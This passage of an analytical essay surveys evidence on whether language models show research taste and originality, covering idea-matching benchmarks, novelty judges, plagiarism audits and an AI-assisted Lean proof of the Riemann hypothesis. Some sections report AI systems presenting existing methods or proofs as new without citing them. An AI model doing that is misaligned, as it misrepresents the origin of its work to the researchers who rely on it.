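The human level is a demanding comparison because nobody asked researchers in December 2025 to write proposals from the same frozen collection. Researchers writing the 2026 papers could read each other's work as it came out, and some of the papers continue a project by the same group. Zhong and colleagues therefore describe the human level as a reference line rather than a competitor under equal conditions. Nobody knows how 300 human proposals would score, so the 18% can't show how far models are behind people at the same task.

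The human papers also had a larger pool of possible matches, with 5,187 other papers in machine learning systems compared with 300 proposals. This probably explains little of the gap, because when Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were human papers, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

### Same problem, different approach

Proposals matched the human papers' problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans. One example involves language models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. On a device with little memory, fetching experts from slow storage wastes time. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses the experts to reuse recent ones. One of Qwen3.8-27B's proposals was nearly the same. Another left the model unchanged and used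 the user's prompt to predict which experts to fetch early. IdeaTaste counts the second proposal as a miss on approach, although both are reasonable responses to the same problem.

In automated research, Zhong and colleagues also labelled the tasks and methods in each document. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agents could read each other's proposals, they covered about 94% of the human papers' use of task labels and 91% of their use of method labels, but only half of their use of particular combinations of labels. Zhong and colleagues concluded that models can identify what a field works on but fall short in deciding how to pursue it. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that models propose different approaches from the ones people publish, and doesn't establish whether those approaches are worse.

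Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for patterns across many ideas instead of matches between individual ones. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and for each one identified four to eight earlier papers that probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those papers and asked each model to propose a new idea. A language model then labelled every human and model idea by the gap it addressed and the kind of method it used.

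| Kind of idea | Human papers | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate literatures, methods or evidence | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing work | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode widened the gap, raising its share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1%. Given the same earlier papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also produced ideas that were more similar to each other than to the human idea.

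The task may explain some of this. The prompt asked for research gaps across a small set of papers, and connecting the papers is an obvious way to answer. Human authors did not start from that set, which Chen and colleagues reconstructed from the finished idea. Rewording the prompt gave similar results, but the models still started from a small set of papers. A fairer test would give the same sets to human researchers and label their proposals too.

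This kind of comparison is useful to a laboratory that plans to run thousands of agents, because each idea can be sensible while the collection leaves most kinds of research untried. The comparison also doesn't penalise unusual ideas, because it counts kinds of ideas regardless of whether anyone later published them.

### Choosing what to do next

Trehan and Chopra tested models on a smaller decision, which direction a project should take after its first results. They built 80 pairs of options from 19 machine-learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026. One option in each pair was a direction the paper's authors had recommended, and the other came from the future-work section of a similar paper. Eight models compared the options in every pair twice, once in each order. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other direction both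 times in 15.0% to 36.2%. Random answers would give 25% for each.

Ten people also answered 23 of the pairs, seeing each pair in only one order, and picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors in both orders on 67.5% of pairs and changed its answer when the order changed on 17.5%, so it would agree about 76% of the time if it saw each pair in only one order. The comparison is rough because the people saw fewer pairs, but it suggests that other researchers don't reliably share the authors' preference either.

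For that reason, Trehan and Chopra report agreement with the authors rather than accuracy, and note that the other direction could be the better one. Authors may also leave their best plan out of a published list of future work. The models' consistent disagreements with the authors are therefore the most informative part of the study. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models preferred the other direction in both orders. Asking several experts about those pairs would show whether the models share a blind spot or had noticed something the authors missed.

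### Does matching penalise original ideas?

Agreement with what other researchers do later is a poor test of originality. If a researcher proposes an idea in 2025 that the field takes up in 2029, HindSight and IdeaTaste both score it much as they would score nonsense, because no paper in their windows resembles it. A competent but obvious proposal that twenty groups are already working on scores well.

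Jiang's results show how hard the two cases are to separate. Among the ideas written with the search tool, those the judge model rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (rank correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. Some of the highly rated ideas probably do merely sound new, since one vague proposal for a game-theoretic framework got 8 out of 10 from the judge and matched no paper. But truly new ideas would produce the same negative correlation, because few people would be about to publish them. Jiang accepts this bias towards conformity as a trade-off and describes the score as a measure of how well ideas anticipate real trends.

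Zhong and colleagues tried to answer the objection. Eleven experienced reviewers read 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which, and each document got two reviews. Half of the proposals overlapped with a 2026 paper, sometimes only in the problem they addressed, and the other half did not. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
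|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

The unmatched proposals did worst on all four ratings, and Zhong and colleagues infer that they are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The table gives only modest support for that, because the two groups of proposals score almost the same on overall rating and contribution and differ mainly on feasibility and expected success. An original idea would also seem riskier to a reviewer, so overlooked opportunities would get lower ratings for expected success too.

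The difference in expected success is 7.6 points, or about a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale. Each average comes from 96 reviews. If individual ratings typically vary by one step, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, and it would be larger if it accounted for the small number of reviewers and the two reviews per document. The difference could be real, but a repeat of the study could easily fail to reproduce it.

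The gap between proposals and papers is larger but harder to interpret. Reviewers suspected that an AI had written the document in 86% of proposal reviews and 39% of paper reviews, so the blinding worked poorly. They also read the abstracts, and a published abstract usually reports that the method worked, which would raise the paper's expected success.

The reviews also count against IdeaTaste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals got the highest rating, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5, yet its idea-matching scores were among the lowest. These ratings are rough because there were only 16 proposals per model, but a measure of taste shouldn't give the top score to the model whose proposals reviewers liked least. Llama may have matched more papers because it described problems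 in general terms that fit many of them.

Zhong and colleagues write that high matching doesn't imply quality and that low matching doesn't imply a lack of it. Their benchmark can show whether a model anticipates a field's choices, which would help someone predict what competitors will publish, but it can't yet show that a model has poor taste. Measuring the average quality of unmatched proposals wouldn't show that either, because an overlooked opportunity might be one proposal in several hundred. Finding it would mean picking the unmatched proposals that reviewers like best and carrying them out.

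### What the model may already know

Jiang's test period starts in June 2023, but Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, so its training data may include papers from the first six months of the period it was supposed to predict. Both sets of ideas came from the same model, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone.

*IdeaScientist (2026)* describes a quick check for this problem. Five models each received the titles of ten papers from after the cut-off and were asked what the papers contained. No model recognised any of them. This makes word-for-word memorisation of those papers unlikely, but a model could fail to recognise a title and still have learned the paper's method.

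Leaked papers don't seem to have raised the scores on IdeaTaste. Two of the six models tested finished training before 2026, so they can't have seen any of the 2026 papers it uses. They reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer models reached 14%. Zhong and colleagues also split the papers at March, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training data end. Relative to the human level, the model did better on the earlier papers in 9 of 16 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce.

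Citation tests are more exposed to memorization because models remember famous papers better. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found that how well a model remembers a paper is related to how often people cite it, and attributes both partly to the author's visibility and the topic's prominence. The relationship also appeared for papers from 2024, most of which had two citations or fewer when the models' training ended. A model may therefore remember discussion of a paper that its citation count didn't yet reflect, and removing names and citation counts from the test wouldn't remove that memory. *PreScience* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers, notes that many existing datasets still use papers from before the models' training ended.

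### How long to wait for the verdict

Waiting longer to score a model's ideas gives a more reliable result, but the model is older by then. *MIRAI* (2026), a system that predicts the impact of papers one to five years after publication, treats the longer periods as more stable measures of influence. But in 2026, a five-year record exists only for papers from 2021 or earlier. Shorter periods are noisier. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which predicts citations from a paper's text, did worse on papers from 2025, which had at most a year to collect citations before the count that December. According to the paper, a strict test would fix the dates for papers and citation counts in advance, then follow every new paper for the same length of time.

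Tests that match ideas to later papers can produce results sooner. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) limits a model to five forecasts per topic and checks them against papers from the next three months. Without the limit, a model could list every plausible idea and be right about many of them. But most papers that appear within three months were already under way when the model made its forecast. A short window therefore tests knowledge of current work more than judgement about what is worth starting, as do the earliest papers in IdeaTaste.

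One remedy is to keep the proposals and score them again. Zhong and colleagues run IdeaTaste as a public leaderboard that compares today's proposals with papers published afterward. Rescoring the unmatched proposals from 2026 in 2028 and 2031 would take little work and would show how many of them had since appeared in papers.

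## Checking that an idea is new and that it works

A proposal that matches no later paper may still match an earlier one, and neither IdeaTaste nor HindSight would show that an idea had already been published. Before crediting a model with conceptual insight, evaluators also have to search earlier papers and find out whether the idea works, because many new ideas don't.

### What a literature search can prove

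An idea is new only if nothing similar exists anywhere, including in old theses, neighbouring fields and other languages. One earlier paper is enough to show that an idea isn't new, but a search that finds nothing can't prove that it is, because similar work may exist in places nobody searched or under different terms. The answer also depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. The share of proposals that count as new can range from almost all, if any difference is enough, to almost none, if ideas that share a general approach are treated as the same.

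Automated checks need a fixed rule for similarity, and a simple rule can reject new ideas or accept old ones. In formal mathematics, for example, a checker could call a theorem new if it is missing from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked results. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that this rule would count trivial theorems as new, along with results published only in ordinary papers.

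A good search has four steps, which the long-documents example can illustrate. The researcher in that example noticed that her model's accuracy fell as the number of people named in a document rose.

1. State the claim precisely enough for an earlier paper to contradict it. "My explanation is new" is too vague to check. "At a fixed document length, errors rise with the number of people named" is specific enough.
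2. Search in several vocabularies. Language-processing researchers might write about entities or coreference, while psychologists might write about interference in memory.
3. Compare the idea with the nearest papers component by component: the problem, the observation, the method and the test. The comparison shows whether she has repeated one paper, combined two or changed something.
4. Show a specialist the nearest papers and ask whether anything is closer.

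Whoever searches for prior work should report the date of the search, the search terms and the closest match. "We found nothing closer than this paper" is a weaker claim than "this is novel", but other people can check it.

### Experts who assumed plagiarism

Searching under other words matters because a language model can restate a known method in new terms. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the originals. Of the 50 documents, 36 were proposals newly written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that two earlier teams had published to showcase their systems.

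The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original method, to 5, for a method that corresponds part by part to one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant that the document took much of its method from two or three papers without crediting them. Eighteen documents scored 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the original papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of all the documents. They could not reach the authors in the other six. Five of the 12 were among the 14 published examples. One of the five proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which an existing paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix.

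The 24% comes from only 50 documents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. Telling experts to presume plagiarism probably helped them find it, but it may also have led them to see copying where there was none. In four cases, the original authors lowered the score by at least two points. Human proposals also overlap with earlier work, and Gupta and Pruthi did not search any of them for copying in the same way, so we can't conclude from the 24% that models copy more than people do.

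In tests of automatic detectors, GPT-4o disguised the methods of 480 papers as new proposals, and two models then tried to detect the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised the copying when they were given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, found none of the 36 sources they were tested on. Every proposal in this test was a copy, though, so the table doesn't show how often a detector would flag an original idea as copied.

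These models are now old, but uncredited borrowing has continued. First Proof tests AI systems on unpublished research problems from mathematicians. *Beyond Correctness* reports that systems solved several problems in the second batch by translating a published proof line by line, keeping its notation but not citing it.

### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, in a post he later deleted but which is quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions.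 The Decoder reported that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution.

A month later, OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) described the ten results as previously published solutions that GPT-5 had located, and said people had missed them because both the problems and their solutions are scattered across many sources. The episode was therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 could do original mathematics. It was good evidence that GPT-5 could help with the hardest part of a novelty check, because it found matches that the person maintaining the list had missed.

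Models have since solved Erdős problems that do seem to have been open. In January 2026, the AI system Aristotle produced a proof for Problem 728. A forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving looked for one and found none, though *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that one could still exist. Problem 397, by contrast, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

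*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives an idea of how often AI results that seem new turn out to have a precedent, using a community list of AI work on Erdős problems up to June 2026. In about 60 entries, an AI system worked with little human help and nobody has identified comparable literature. In about 25 more, somebody found comparable literature afterwards. So roughly 30% of these results had a precedent, and that share could rise but not fall as people search the literature for the other 60.

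By September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), with a computer-checked proof for each. These checks don't show whether anyone had proved the results before or whether the proofs contain a new idea. Benchmark builders also have to keep checking that their problems are open. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, dropped one after its builders found the answer in the literature.

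### Asking a model whether an idea is new

People who build idea-generating systems rarely have time for a specialist's search, so many use a judge model to assess whether each idea is novel. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, systematically tested such judges. The researchers took their labels from reviews of papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR 2026. They counted a paper's idea as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area. They reversed each condition to find unoriginal ideas.

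Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that this produced 154 novel and 145 unoriginal ideas. A third set contains 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote after being told only a research area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that these were less novel than the human ideas in the first set. To check, they gave a computer science professor 30 pairs, including 25 that their strongest judge had got wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time.

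Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted as judges. The table shows how well three of them sorted the human ideas into novel and unoriginal when the researchers changed one part of the setup at a time. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives both categories equal weight.

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.5 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| No warning against trivial contributions | 73.9 | 69.2 | 76.6 |
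| No definition of novelty | 81.2 | 74.0 | 61.4 |
| Five related abstracts supplied | 80.2 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| Low reasoning effort | 73.9 | 70.3 | 72.6 |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 14 points in the standard setup, but GPT-5.4 leads by 3 without the warning against trivial contributions. A prompt that works well for one judge may therefore work badly for another.

The largest change came when judges compared a human idea with a generated one. One prompt included a statement that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Removing that statement lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the same edit changed its accuracy by only about 7 points, so a team that tested its judge only on human papers would have missed the problem.

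Ties counted as errors and judges often tied, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 came to prefer unoriginal ideas. Mentioning reviewers may also have helped for the wrong reason, by leading the judge to pick the idea that resembled a real conference paper. But the instability is real even if some labels are wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Letting the judge search the literature helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches scored 78 on the set with generated ideas, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with a simple search, and cost ten times as much. Search results could also mislead a judge. One judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing components. It failed at the component-by-component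 step, because finding every component in print does not show that anyone has combined them.

These swings make it hard to interpret reports that a new system produces more novel ideas than an old one. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, changing the prompt moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. Anyone making such a comparison should run it with several reasonable prompts and report the range of results.

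### When judges and experts disagree

Zhong and colleagues cite a different study for their statement that judges disagree with experts about novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) studied research questions rather than full ideas. They reconstructed 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers, then had models read the earlier work behind each question and write five of their own. For 50 questions, two experts and two judge models compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and chose the less obvious one.

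| Evaluator | Preferred the real question | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The second expert's preference, 28 questions to 19, could be chance. Choosing the highest-scoring of five questions also biases the judges' scores in favour of GPT-5.5, because the top-scoring question is likely to be one that a judge has overrated. Still, the first expert's conclusions were nearly opposite to Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and this selection is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

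The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. A measure of text similarity would not have shown this, because the real questions were closer in wording to those papers than the models' questions were. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when asked to rate how tied each question was to a single source, from 0 (broadest) to 3. It gave the real questions 0.47 on average and the models' best questions between 1.00 and 1.55. A rubric for specific faults may therefore be more useful than a novelty score.

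Judges also tend to avoid strong verdicts. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on expert-written ideas that people had scored for novelty from 1 to 5, and found that the models favoured the middle of the scale. This makes the few exceptional ideas hard to pick out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) warns that a judge reading only the proposal may reward an idea for leaving out its sources.

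Newer judges look better on average. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 ideas correlated with human experts' scores at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Astra matched the experts' agreement with one another on novelty but not on soundness. *IdeaScientist* found a similar result for overall proposal quality. Two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and the three best judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

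The *IdeaScientist* comparison slightly flatters the judges, because an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert's score. If two experts correlate at $r$ and their errors are independent, a third expert of the same quality should correlate with their average at

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}} = 0.56 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1.56}} \approx 0.63$$

The judges fall a little short of that, although with 50 proposals the difference could be noise. These results support using a recent judge to screen a large pool of ideas. They don't show that its coverage of the literature is good enough to confirm that a particular idea is new, and they may not hold once someone trains a model to get high scores from the judge.

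### No inventions in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5.0 in a similar role to find out whether TasteVal's high scorers had invented anything. It searched the literature and sorted 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes. It also labelled the experts' official submissions.

| Class | What it means | Share of expert submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe with different settings | 20% |
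| Composed | Combines published components in a way nobody had published | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published component | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural component that is not in the literature | 0% |

None of the 540 model submissions was Invented either, and the same was true of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the highest-scoring runs. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, while most from better runs were Composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

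The models' lack of inventions doesn't show that they can't invent, because the experts invented nothing either. A clearly scored task with 40 GPU hours may not call for invention, since a sensible researcher would adapt a known method before trying a new one. The experts' result is also weak evidence about people, because there were only 24 experts. If each made one official submission, finding no inventions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, and the 8% in the Modified class would be just two submissions.

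The labels are uncertain because labelling a component Invented means claiming that it did not exist before. A labeller that searches hard will nearly always find a related component, and may then call an invention a modification. Sternlicht and colleagues saw a judge make this kind of error after reading related papers. A labeller that searches badly would instead call a modification an invention, but the first error is more likely here because no component was labelled Invented.

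Test builders can measure that error. They could take components that specialists agree were new when they appeared, describe them in the style of a TasteVal submission, and let the labeller search only earlier papers. The components should be recent enough that the labeller didn't see them in training. If the labeller recognised most of them as new, the zero would be good evidence that Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline without inventing anything, but it would be weak evidence if the labeller called most of them Modified.

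### Judging whether a plan could work

A new idea can come with an experiment that can't test it, for example because the comparison is unfair or the training data contain the answers. *SoundnessBench*, Zhong and colleagues' other example of unreliable judges, covers this problem. Ho and colleagues took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, removed the results, and labelled each proposal sound or unsound from the reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve models then judged the proposals, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one that told them to reject anything not clearly strong.

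| Prompt | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt reduced that to about 20%, mostly because the models rejected more proposals overall. The last column shows that they became no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, sound or not. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and its average rose from 62.7% to 69.3%.

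Using a judge as a filter has a small practical effect. If half of the proposals in a pool were unsound, about 45% of those approved under the standard prompt would still be unsound. The strict prompt would lower this to about 35%, but the judge would also reject nearly two thirds of the sound proposals.

Some of the errors may come from the labels, because the ICLR reviewers had read the full papers and could have spotted flaws that aren't visible in the proposals. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers label 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labeled unsound. But only one researcher labeled each proposal, so some of these labels will be wrong too.

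### What happened when people carried the ideas out

Even a sound plan may produce a disappointing result, so the only sure way to learn whether an idea works is to carry it out. Two Stanford studies followed AI and human ideas from first impressions to finished projects. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-processing researchers to write one idea each on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy through better prompts. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote both the human and AI ideas in a common style. Then 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written which.

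The reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, at 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Most thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it around the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers agreed only 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing. A high novelty rating also didn't mean that an idea was new. Two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues published as examples were among Gupta and Pruthi's confirmed cases of copying. The reviewers had spent about half an hour on each idea and were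 not asked to search for earlier work it might have copied.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by randomly assigning 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to researchers. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out one idea and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

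| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and ended up lower on every one. With 43 projects, however, none of those final differences is significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not that they were worse.

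Reviewers who saw only the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. Once reviewers had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and heavy computing needs. Changes made to the ideas while they were being carried out explain little of the fall in scores. The clearest change was to six AI ideas that called for human evaluators but were scored automatically instead. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

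The drop in novelty scores is the most puzzling, because an idea doesn't become less new when somebody carries it out. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily in a finished paper with code. Or the original ratings may have partly measured excitement, since novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.72 in the first study. Either way, a written proposal's novelty score isn't a reliable measure of novelty alone.

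Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, and all the ideas concerned prompting, so the scores can't be applied to systems from 2026. The design is still worth repeating with newer models and other kinds of research. If a benchmark rates thousands of ideas, researchers could carry out a few dozen chosen at random to see whether the ratings predict results. In Si and colleagues' data, the correlation between scores given before and after the ideas were carried out was mostly weak, and for excitement about the AI ideas it was negative.

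## Looking for conceptual insight in checked mathematics

In mathematics, carrying out an idea means proving something with it, and a computer can check the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof written as code and accepts it only if every step follows from a few axioms or from earlier steps. Si and colleagues needed about 100 hours of work per idea, followed by human reviews, and still got uncertain answers, whereas a proof checker gives a definite answer about correctness. But it accepts any correct proof, whether the proof opens a new field, combines known results in a routine way, or establishes a theorem nobody cares about, so evidence of conceptual insight has to come from elsewhere.

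Three results that mathematicians were discussing in November 2026 make good test cases because AI had a large part in each. They are a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a faster way to connect a network, and a record in the search for unusual curves.

### What Lean confirmed about the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. One way to state it gives every whole number $n$ a weight $\Lambda(n)$, which is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and adds up the weights as far as $X$:

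$$\psi(X) = \sum_{n \le X} \Lambda(n)$$

Up to 10, the powers of 2 (2, 4 and 8) contribute $3\log 2$, the powers of 3 contribute $2\log 3$, and 5 and 7 contribute $\log 5$ and $\log 7$, for a total of 7.83. For large $X$ the total is close to $X$. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error is never much larger than $\sqrt{X}$:

$$|\psi(X) - X| \le C\sqrt{X}\,(\log X)^2$$

for some constant $C$ and all $X \ge 2$.

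On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later based on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

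The theorem is true, but mathematicians can't yet explain the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Lean and Mathlib communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

### Seventeen million lines, then seventy-six thousand

The length of the proof is a poor measure of how much Claude had to think of, as later versions show. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes two rewrites by the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau, several colleagues and Claude. The table compares them with the original and with Claude's earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

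| Lean proof | Total lines | Code only (counting rules differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17.4 million | about 15 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable rewrite | 477,000 | about 300,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact rewrite | 113,000 | about 76,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | about 10.5 million |

The compact rewrite has about 0.5% as much code as the original. Deleting unused code would not have achieved this. Volunteers who tried could remove only about 8%, and their version never compiled. They also found that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the original. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

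The Fermat proof is a useful control because it follows an argument mathematicians already knew, developed by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in the process. The example shows that thirteen million lines of Lean can be correct without containing a new central idea.

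Page counts are no better. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Jay used the larger figure to estimate that the compact rewrite would fill nearly 1,300 pages. With the smaller figure, the same calculation gives about 310.

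A better measure would exclude what was already known. Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results that the proof uses. Someone could extend that census to the whole proof and mark every intermediate theorem that has a counterpart in the literature. Most of the remaining theorems would be technical steps, but any new idea should be among them.

### The suggestion that amazed Alpöge

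Alpöge's announcement does identify one candidate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes it at length. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov for an easier version of the hypothesis, which replaces whole numbers with polynomials. Stepanov had to show that a curve does not have too many points of a certain kind. Suppose that there are $N$ of them, and that somebody can build a function of degree $d$ that is zero at every one of them, $m$ times over. Such a function has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so

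$$Nm \le d \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

The repeated zeros make the bound strong. A function's zero is repeated when its derivative is also zero there, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nobody could simply copy the argument for them.

Alpöge says the way around this began with two ideas in a simplified setting, one of them already "new and shocking". Alpöge then guided the work to the right analogous setting, where they considered a chain of *theta lifts*. These operations turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain imitates one repeat of a zero. Claude suggested that the chain should have length $\sqrt{X}$, which means a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

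This is better evidence of insight than any line count, because it is a particular suggestion at a particular point in the work. It is still hard to weigh. Alpöge follows it with "And yet, what else could it be?", which may only show that good ideas often look inevitable afterwards, but could also mean that any specialist who had got that far would have tried $\sqrt{X}$ first. Few people can judge, because other experts can't make sense of the sketch, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. One told the magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

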